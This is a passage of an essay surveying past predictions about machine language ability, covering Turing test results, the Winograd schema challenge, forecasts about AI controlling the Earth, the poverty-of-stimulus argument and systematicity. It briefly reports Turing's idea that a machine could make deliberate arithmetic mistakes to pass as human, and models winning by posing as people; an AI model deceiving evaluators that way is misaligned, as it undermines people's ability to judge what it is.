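| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators could not reliably pick out the human. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the actual human. Turing's forecast, which came true about 25 years late, was less demanding because it allowed interrogators to be right up to 70 percent of the time. Both models met that standard overall even without the persona, although the undergraduates alone identified them correctly slightly more than 70 percent of the time.

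It also took far more memory than Turing expected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* (2023) that Turing's estimate of a billion bits comes to 125 megabytes, while the weights of GPT-3.5 take up 700 gigabytes, almost 6,000 times as much. This would probably have surprised Bar-Hillel less than Turing, since Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need an encyclopedia.

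The bottom of the table shows that the test is a poor measure of language ability. ELIZA missed Turing's figure by only seven percentage points. GPT-4o can translate, summarise and write programs, none of which ELIZA can do, yet it did no better. Sounding like an AI system presumably hurt its score, since the persona made such a large difference to the other two models.

The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typing mistake. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who noticed that a witness was ignorant of something "that any AI should know," so a model can lose by knowing too much. Turing foresaw a problem of this kind and suggested that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

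Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test. He uses two phrases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to distinguish "friendly conversation" with an ordinary person from "aggressive probing" by an expert who knows where AI systems go wrong. Rapaport thinks language models pass the first kind of test and fail the second. He would rather ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges.

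Researchers in Finland ran another Turing test, this time in Finnish, which offers a model far less text to learn from than English. They expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges identified the model correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and couldn't decide in three. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could easily be 35 or 60 percent, but it is unlikely to be above Turing's 70 percent.

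Many people had treated five minutes of small talk as a serious test of understanding, though a defender of the requirement claim could reasonably say it never was one. Brooks observes that ChatGPT has roughly the command of language that people used to imagine in a machine as intelligent as a person, but that this isn't the clear sign of intelligence they expected. He had himself predicted that a program like ChatGPT could never keep up a humanlike standard, because he believed human language depends so heavily on things outside language. He now describes his arguments for this as "challenged or broken" and says he doesn't yet know how to fix them.

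### The trophy and the suitcase

Long before language models, the computer scientist Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto thought that the Turing test rewarded trickery, since chatbots won competitions by changing the subject or making jokes. He wanted a test that was easy to mark and hard to fake, and he found the idea for one in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis, published in 1972. Winograd had discussed a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence." The word "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators.

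Levesque proposed the *Winograd schema challenge* in a 2011 paper, and he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a fuller version in 2012. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. As with Bar-Hillel's toy box, the reader has to know something about how objects fit inside one another.

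Any rule that ignores the changed word does no better than guessing. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it will score 50 percent. Levesque and his colleagues also excluded pairs that a program could solve by associating words. They wouldn't allow a pair about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

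With those routes closed, they thought, a program would have to use the changed word as people do. It would have to know that an object fails to fit when it is too large or its container is too small, and work out which applies. Other schemas required knowledge of gratitude, college fees or how people behave at parties. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two colleagues (2022) recall a further assumption that a system with this knowledge would know much more besides and have a way to learn still more, all of which a high score was supposed to indicate.

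For several years the test seemed as hard as its designers had hoped. The winner of a 2016 competition got 58 percent right, hardly better than guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first result clearly above chance to 2018, when a system scored 57.1 percent on the standard collection. In October of that year Google released BERT, a neural network trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), it began breaking records on many language tests. But on a reworded version of the Winograd challenge, systems based on BERT at first did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

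Researchers then beat the challenge within a year. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 percent accuracy on the 273 sentences researchers most often used. In June, another team scored 89.0 percent on the reworded version, and in November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 percent on the 273 sentences. In 2020, GPT-3 scored nearly 90 percent without extra training on this kind of problem.

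In the basic method, a program replaces "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and picks whichever version a language model gives a higher probability. The best systems of 2019 added training on thousands of similar sentences.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system has common sense, "let alone" intelligence. Several people had warned of this. In 2011, Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he solved it. The same year, Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding.

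Hofstadter was right that a program could pass the test without understanding language in general. But he expected engineers to invent tricks for one narrow kind of puzzle, whereas most of the improvement came from pretraining on ordinary text, which also raised scores on translation, summarising and answering questions.

It is harder to say how much common sense the successful systems had. Melanie Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) that some schemas allowed shortcuts. In one, a sports car passes a mail truck because it was going "faster" or "slower". A model can answer by associating sports cars with speed, which is the racecar problem that the designers had tried to exclude.

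The pairs do limit how much shortcuts can explain. In a collection made up entirely of pairs, a system that gets a fraction $a$ of the sentences right must get both sentences right in at least $2a-1$ of the pairs. At 90 percent accuracy, it gets both right in at least four pairs out of five. The systems of late 2019 must therefore have been responding to the changed word, though they may often have done so through associations, like the one between sports cars and speed, rather than by reasoning about what happened.

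Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to remove such associations. In 2019 they released WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 sentences written by paid contributors, after filtering out those that a simple AI system could solve too easily. Models that had matched people on the original schemas did much worse on WinoGrande. Within two years, larger models trained on thousands of WinoGrande examples scored close to 90 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. But the filter had removed the twins of many sentences. When a later study used only complete pairs and gave credit only when both answers were right, the models scored well below people.

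If the systems of 2019 had no common sense, the designers were wrong that passing the test required it. If the systems had some, the claim held in a changed form, since a system can evidently acquire a little common sense without the ability to learn more that was supposed to come with it. Either way, passing didn't require general intelligence. The first systems to reach 90 percent were built to fill in missing words and sort sentences into categories, and they couldn't hold a conversation or do most of what people do.

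### When language was supposed to arrive

After the 2016 competition, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that it was hard to believe AI would take over the world when it couldn't tell what "it" refers to in a sentence. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had seriously discussed the same comparison in 2010. A sceptic there could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, but not a superintelligence controlling the Earth's destiny.

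Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", in the sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. The commenter compared the sceptic to someone sixty years earlier who thought a computer might play legal chess but could never defeat grandmasters. Going from legal chess to defeating grandmasters had taken a few decades, and the commenter doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take so long. Yudkowsky replied, "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline", as quoted by Matthew Barnett (2023) in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

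Someone in the thread objected that a few decades earlier the same person would have said this about playing good chess, and would almost certainly have been wrong. Others answered that understanding language takes a much deeper model of the world than playing chess does. One suggested that a fairer comparison would be a machine that could learn any board game without built-in rules and play it expertly. DeepMind's MuZero came close in 2019. It learned chess, shogi and Go without a built-in model of their rules, though it was told which moves were legal in the current position. It can't understand a sentence or control anything beyond its games.

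Another participant noticed that the word "understanding" seemed to imply general intelligence. This may explain much of the remark's appeal, because a machine that already had general intelligence would seem much closer to controlling the Earth.

Barnett's post is mainly about whether AI would grasp human values, but in it he also guesses that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected AI to understand language only just before it reached human-level general intelligence, too late for that ability to be used to make AI safe. In support, he quotes one of those colleagues, Rob Bensinger, who wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people in general science ability. Bensinger said this had changed some of his models of AI.

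Whether the claim about order has failed depends on how long "just before" can last. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and more than six years later no AI system controls the Earth. But about forty years passed between the first programs that could play a full legal game of chess and Deep Blue's victory. If the 2010 commenter's "few decades" means a similar gap, the remark can't be tested until around 2060.

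The version that Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky's circle has done worse, because developers have had several years to use AI that understands instructions. Bensinger's example failed most clearly, since AI systems began writing fluent English in 2020 but didn't settle famous open problems in mathematics until 2026.

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky attributed the mistake to how much easier it had been to picture the endpoint, where a machine has every ability, than the earlier stages, where it has only some. He thought the mistake had been somewhat predictable, since abilities were always going to arrive in some order. Aaronson doubts that anyone could have worked out the order. Even with hindsight, he knows of no principle he could have used to predict what was coming, and he says researchers still can't predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

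### What came with language

The strong claim, that understanding language needs human-level general intelligence, has failed. In 2023, GPT-4 could translate, converse and follow complicated instructions. But Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that it got only 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right without outside tools. A person who speaks several languages can nearly always do such a multiplication with pencil and paper.

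Using language doesn't even require broad knowledge if the subject matter is narrow. For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research trained very small neural networks on stories that used only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Networks with fewer than 10 million weights (GPT-3 has 175 billion) wrote several paragraphs of consistent and almost perfectly grammatical English. Such a network can continue a story about a child who drops an ice cream, but it has had no chance to learn any law or chemistry.

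Models that learned from a wide range of text picked up a great deal besides language. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 percent. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that the comparison group included too many people who had failed before, and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a more typical group. That is still a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which already wrote fluent English, so fluency alone evidently didn't bring legal reasoning.

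OpenAI did no special training for these exams. On the multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the finished model 74.0 percent, so most of this ability came from pretraining, in which the model learned only to predict text. This supports the claim, rarely made before deep learning, that a machine that learns language from enough text will also acquire much of the knowledge in it and some ability to reason with that knowledge.

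Even specialists underestimated how quickly this would happen. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores for June 2022. They expected about 57 percent on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the best model reached 68. They expected about 13 percent on competition mathematics problems, and the best model reached 50. The mathematics result is weaker evidence that reasoning ability comes with language ability, because Google had trained that model, Minerva, further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics.

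## The claim that grammar needs built-in symbolic rules

The small networks that learned to write English from children's stories had no grammar programmed into them, though many linguists and philosophers had thought a learner would need some in advance. Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the period, argued from the 1960s on that children hear too little to learn grammar unless they are born with part of it. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a separate argument about the form in which a mind holds grammar. They said that understanding language takes symbols that combine according to rules, which the neural networks of the day did not have.

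### What a child hears

Linguists call Chomsky's argument the *poverty of the stimulus*. The usual example is the yes-no question. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A rule that moves the first "is" in the sentence would produce this result, and so would a rule that moves the "is" in the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry." Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker would say, while moving the main-clause "is" gives the correct question, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

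Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. Most of what the child hears fits several of these rules. Sentences that would rule out the wrong ones are rare, and parents seldom explain which sentences are ungrammatical.
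3. Children nevertheless arrive at the correct rule.
4. A learner with no special preparation for language would have no reliable way to pick it out.
5. So children must have an inborn bias, specific to language, towards the correct rule.

There is good evidence for step 3. In experiments that Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama published in 1987, children from about four and a half consistently used the main-clause rule. For step 2, Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than one in a thousand sentences spoken to children would show which rule is correct. At five words a sentence, though, a child who has heard 10 million words could still have heard up to 2,000 such sentences.

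Most of the dispute is about step 4. Other sentences might help a learner indirectly, for example by showing that "the dog that is barking" is a unit that "it" can replace. Chomsky was explaining how children learn, but if step 4 holds for every learner, it also predicts that a machine without built-in grammar will fail to learn grammar from the same evidence.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book would lack it, and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

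A system of symbols explains why people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If a mind represents the first thought by putting a symbol for John and a symbol for the girl into the two slots of "loves", it can represent the second by swapping them. In a neural network, the pattern of activity for one thought need not share any parts with the pattern for the other.

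The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes the challenge as a dilemma. Spelled out, it is:

1. Thought is systematic, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
2. Either a network's internal states have parts that it can recombine, as symbols do, or they do not.
3. If they do not, nothing about the network explains why the ability to think one thought should bring the ability to think the other.
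4. If they do, the network is a symbol system that happens to run on a network, and the explanation comes from the symbols.
5. So networks either fail to explain systematicity or offer no alternative to symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to using networks to build a symbol system, so they never said that a network could not behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) insist on this point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, where they imagine a language with only four sentences. A machine could handle it perfectly with a list of all four, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker who knows three of them also knows the fourth.

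This makes the dilemma hard to refute, because a network that behaves systematically may have a symbol system inside it, but part of it can still be tested. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) side with Fodor and Pylyshyn but accept that a training method that reliably produced these abilities in ordinary networks would contradict their main criticism. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that their view was neutral on whether anything is inborn. A network that learned to use symbols from examples would refute the claim that a machine needs them built in, but not the claim that it needs them.

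### Learning to jump twice

For thirty years the two sides argued mostly from thought experiments and small networks. Then *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" and has to produce the right sequence of actions, in this case two left turns, a jump and three steps. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the recurrent network, a design that processes a sentence one word at a time and was then standard for translation. They held back different commands for testing each time.

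| Commands kept for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations using "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations using "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the training data contained the command "jump" by itself and every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". A person who knows what "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" mean will understand "jump twice", but the networks almost never did. They did better with "turn left" because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left". Even with "turn left", one network correctly interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said no human mind has this kind of gap.

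The weakness also affected translation. Lake and Baroni taught a network that "I am daxy" is "je suis daxiste" in French by repeating the pair a thousand times. When they tested it on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", it translated only one correctly. With "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training, it got all eight right. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concluded that recurrent networks generalise by similarity, as Fodor had conjectured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that more careful tuning helped somewhat.

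The same two researchers, Lake and Baroni, got a very different result in 2023 by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own invented grammar. In one grammar "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" means three red circles. In the test, the network received a few examples from a new grammar and an instruction to carry out. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to work out the grammar from the examples alone.

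Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of puzzle. They answered 80.7 percent of the questions correctly, and the network answered 82.4 percent correctly. The figures are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human-like mistakes about as often as people do. When the best version always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. On the "jump" test, a network trained this way was wrong 0.22 percent of the time, while the same type of network with ordinary training was wrong 99.27 percent of the time. The network trained this way still failed every item in the test with longer sequences.

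Critics think this shows less than it seems to. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 puzzles used to check the network during training had combinations of rules that also occurred in its training puzzles, ignoring which word or colour plays which part. The network could have memorised those combinations. On the puzzle it handled worst, it was right only 41 percent of the time and kept confusing "twice" with "thrice". Goodale and Mascarenhas report that it struggles with rules even slightly outside the range of its training. For instance, no training rule produced more than eight circles, so "repeat five times" was within the range and "repeat nine times" was not, although someone who understands the first will also understand the second.

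So an ordinary network can become systematic through training, but only reliably within the range of what it has trained on. This limits a language model less, because it trains on a vast variety of text, including stories and articles that introduce new names and terms and then use them in new combinations. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. They gave it 14 worked examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into shorter ones and solve those in order. It got at least 99 percent right on every SCAN test, including the one with longer sequences. With examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it got 16 percent. The result depended partly on people having worked out how to divide up the commands, but nobody had built symbolic machinery into the model.

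### What is inside a trained network

Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that a network this systematic must have learned a symbol system. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that the original argument was about the structure of mental representations, so researchers have to examine a network's internal representations, not only its behaviour, to answer it.

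In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for grammatical structure in the language model BERT. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers, or vector. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree, in which "dog" in "The dog that is barking is hungry" is closer to "hungry" than to some of the words between them. Hewitt and Manning found a simple mathematical transformation of BERT's vectors after which the distances between words roughly matched the distances in the tree. BERT had learned only from text, without any such trees. The result shows that BERT's vectors contain information about grammatical structure, but not that BERT uses it.

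In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer questions about this text, a model must keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt found that the models add one vector to the representations of both "Alice" and "France", and a different one to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". When they swapped these vectors, the models answered as if Alice lived in Thailand's capital, which is evidence that the models use the vectors to match people with countries.

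This looks much like putting symbols into slots. It also resembles a network that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, which represents "John as the one who loves" by combining a vector for John with a vector for the role. Smolensky agreed that networks, unlike symbol systems, are not automatically systematic. Whether such vectors count as symbols depends partly on how symbols are defined. The vectors can be recombined, but they are approximate in a way that the symbols in a conventional program are not. Nobody has shown that everything a language model does with grammar works like this. On present evidence, Fodor and Pylyshyn seem to have been right that a systematic machine needs something like parts it can recombine, but training can produce those parts without anyone designing them.

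### Errors that people seldom make

If a model's symbols are only approximate, it should mix up who did what to whom more often than people do. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, looked for such errors with deliberately simple questions. In one item, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They put questions like this to seven language models and 400 people and collected 26,680 answers.

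As a group, the models did no better than guessing. The best, ChatGPT-4, got 83 percent right, while Llama 2 and Falcon got 66 percent. People did much better and almost never changed their answer when asked the same question again, while the models often did. Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models lack an operation for combining words into larger meanings, but that would be hard to reconcile with ChatGPT-4 scoring far above chance. Dentella and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes, which is a strict standard because the other 349 people made some.

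A different failure is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is probably because texts usually mention the celebrity first, and training to predict the next word strengthens the link only in that direction. When the fact is in the prompt, models can state it in either direction. They can therefore interpret both sentences, as systematicity demands, but can't always retrieve a learned fact from both ends. People have a milder form of the same problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

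All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make far fewer errors of the Mary and Lucy kind. By 2026 models were writing long computer programs and formal proofs, which go wrong if the writer confuses which object does what to which. Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on nine types of sentence that linguists consider especially hard to learn, and it scored above 90 percent on every type and above 95 percent on seven of them. But the test measured whether the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so it is only indirect evidence about comprehension.

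### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Tests of this kind usually use *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The dogs are barking" and "The dogs is barking". A model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The most widely used collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. The method is somewhat lenient, because people can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a correct version beside it. But large models do well on it, and their own writing shows that they have learned English grammar.

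Language models start with no grammar and learn a great deal of it. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that they therefore undermine the claim that learning grammar requires inborn principles. He also argued that they are better theories of language than anything Chomsky's school has produced.

The main reply is that the models get far more text than any child. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) cite estimates that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Developers train large models on trillions of words, at least 20,000 times as many. Chomsky argues that a child's evidence is too poor to learn grammar from alone, and a model trained on so much more evidence doesn't test that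 argument.

### Learning from a child's share of words

Researchers have responded by training models on less text. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks teams to build the best model they can from 10 million or 100 million words. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best entry they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90 percent. By this measure, a model can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and it can learn much of that from the first 10 million.

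Competition entries differ from children in other ways. Most go through their text several times, up to ten in recent years, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children. This small share seems to matter little, since two models trained on 4.3 million words, one on conversations with children and one on Wikipedia, got the same BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn differently from children, who presumably depend on being spoken to. That is possible, but researchers disagree about how much children need such speech, and in some societies children hear very little of it.

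BLiMP also covers many constructions that are common in everyday speech, while Chomsky's argument is about rare ones. Yang and colleagues therefore built a test called PoSH-Bench from four examples that linguists have used to support the argument:

- *Yes-no questions* with two verbs such as "is" or "will", as in the barking dog sentence.
- *Islands*, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical.
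- *Binding*, which determines what words like "himself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes himself" is ungrammatical.
- *Wanna*, which can sometimes replace "want to" and sometimes not. "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

Researchers trained transformers on a mixture of everyday speech and simple texts and compared them with GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

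| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions | 55% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| Islands | 68% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
| Binding | 53% | 62% | 73% | 78% |
| Wanna | 65% | 75% | 92% | 44% |

GPT-2 does badly on "wanna", probably because the word is rare in writing. On yes-no questions, Chomsky's own example, the small models hardly did better than guessing, and they improved only with vastly more text. In an earlier study with a similar outcome, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words of conversations with children, and the networks did not learn to form questions by the main-clause rule.

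Yang and colleagues also removed from the training text every sentence that directly showed the correct rule for questions or the other constructions. This made no consistent difference. Models trained on the remaining text still performed above chance on all four constructions, so they must have learned from indirect evidence. This counts against step 4 of the poverty argument, that a general-purpose learner has no reliable way to favour the correct rule. But the models learned most of these constructions much more slowly than children do, so the evidence doesn't show that a general-purpose learner can match a child.

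Yang and colleagues also tested whether built-in grammar could make up the difference. They trained some models on nested brackets before English, steered others towards the tree structure of each sentence, and gave others a short memory that lengthened during training, as a child's does. These changes improved the models' grammar in general, but none of them consistently helped with the four constructions. So a preference for trees alone doesn't explain why children learn so efficiently.

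### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky had another argument that language models are unlike people. If children are born with a universal grammar, they should be unable to learn languages that break its rules. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), the linguist Andrea Moro defines an *impossible language* as one whose rules depend on the position of words in a sequence. Such a rule might negate a sentence by inserting "no" after the third word. In *The New York Times* in 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally easily.

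Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering the BabyLM text. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they reversed part of the sentence or put a verb's ending four words after the verb. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each version and measured how well it predicted new sentences. The models trained on ordinary English learned faster than the others, and the randomly shuffled versions were the hardest to learn.

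Several later studies question how much this proves. A randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn, so any learner would find it hard. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the important cases are the impossible languages that models learn easily, and that there are several. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the experiment never compared rules based on counting words with rules based on phrases, the contrast Chomsky's theory is about. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), linguists still have no solid theory of which languages are impossible.

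Results from other languages are mixed. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), GPT-2 models mostly learned a real language better than altered, impossible versions of it, but their performance did not separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary even between a single language and its impossible versions, and the models often learned the impossible version more easily.

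Models therefore have at most a weak preference for the kinds of language that people speak, which suggests that they lack whatever restricts human learners. They still learn English, so a machine evidently doesn't need those restrictions to learn it. A strong preference would have suggested that general-purpose learning favours human-like grammar by itself, leaving less for a universal grammar to explain.

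### Machines and children

The prediction has failed as a claim about machines. Language models have learned human grammar, and their makers built in neither grammatical rules nor symbols for rules to work on. Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea that systematic behaviour depends on parts that a system can recombine survives in a changed form if the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found are typical of how models handle language, because models learn those tags in training.

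The claim about children remains untested. If a model could form questions as well as a five-year-old after a single pass through 50 million words, in roughly the mixture that children hear, that would show that inborn grammar isn't necessary. No model has done this yet, but the failures so far can't show that inborn grammar is necessary, because children have other advantages over a text model. For example, they can see what people are talking about, and they want things that they can get by speaking. Sight can't be essential, since blind children learn language too. The difference could also come from some general feature of human learning, unrelated to grammar, that researchers may not have thought of yet.

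## The claim that word meaning needs a body and senses

A child who learns the word "cup" has usually held one, whereas a language model trained on text has seen the word only alongside other words. From the 1960s to the 1990s, several philosophers and roboticists argued that a machine in this position would lack something essential, but they disagreed about how this would affect its behaviour. Some predicted that the lack would show, for instance in a long conversation. Others held that the machine wouldn't understand any words even if it behaved perfectly. Experiments on behaviour can test only the first claim.

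### Predictions that a machine without a body would fail

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, sorted intelligent activities into four types in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that significant progress on two of them would require an entirely different kind of computer, whose only model was the human brain.

Dreyfus made the body central to his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought people recognise a thing by starting with a rough sense of the whole, which affects how the details look, rather than by checking off its features. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Dreyfus traced this ability to bodily skill. Feeling silk, for example, takes a practised movement of the hand and some expectation of what the fingers will feel.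 A digital computer has to build up from separately defined details, so he thought it could not match people at recognising complex patterns, even with wheels and mechanical arms. He suspected that language was a skill of the same kind.

He explained common sense in the same way. In a 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, he said that young children know a great deal about water because they have handled it, and that turning this knowledge into a written theory would be massively complex.

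Herbert Simon expected machines to think flexibly long before they could sense and move flexibly. Dreyfus objected that abstract thought might derive from those "lower" abilities, in which case machines could not develop it first.

Brooks came to a similar view by building robots, though he later admitted that ChatGPT had broken some of his arguments. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots built in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it toward places it detected in the distance. No part of the robot held a full model of the room. Brooks defended this approach by pointing to evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while people invented writing only about five thousand years ago. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can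 move around and react to the world.

Stevan Harnad's *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must converse and also do everything else people can do among real objects. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, doubted that any machine could pass Turing's written test unless it could also pass this one. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered any. He also noted that he knew of no species that can speak without being able to act, though many can act without speaking.

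In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French described how an interrogator could identify a machine that lacked human experience of the world. The interrogator first asks a group of people to rate things from 0 to 10, such as how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, and how good dry leaves are as hiding places. The interrogator then asks both candidates the same questions and picks as the human whichever comes closer to the group's average. French thought the answers depend on countless associations that people acquire by living, such as the one between "Flugly" and "cuddly", so only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

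### Arguments that allow perfect behaviour

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, and they identify every character only by its shape. Unknown to Searle, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He argued as follows:

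1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. He does not come to understand Chinese by doing it.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding, in him or in a computer.

Searle assumes from the start that the machine answers perfectly, so good answers can't count against his argument. Language models have made his Chinese room less fanciful. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce each word or part of a word. Someone with the weights and enough paper could do the calculation by hand and, like the person in Searle's room, not learn any Chinese, though at one operation a second each word would take about 11,000 years.

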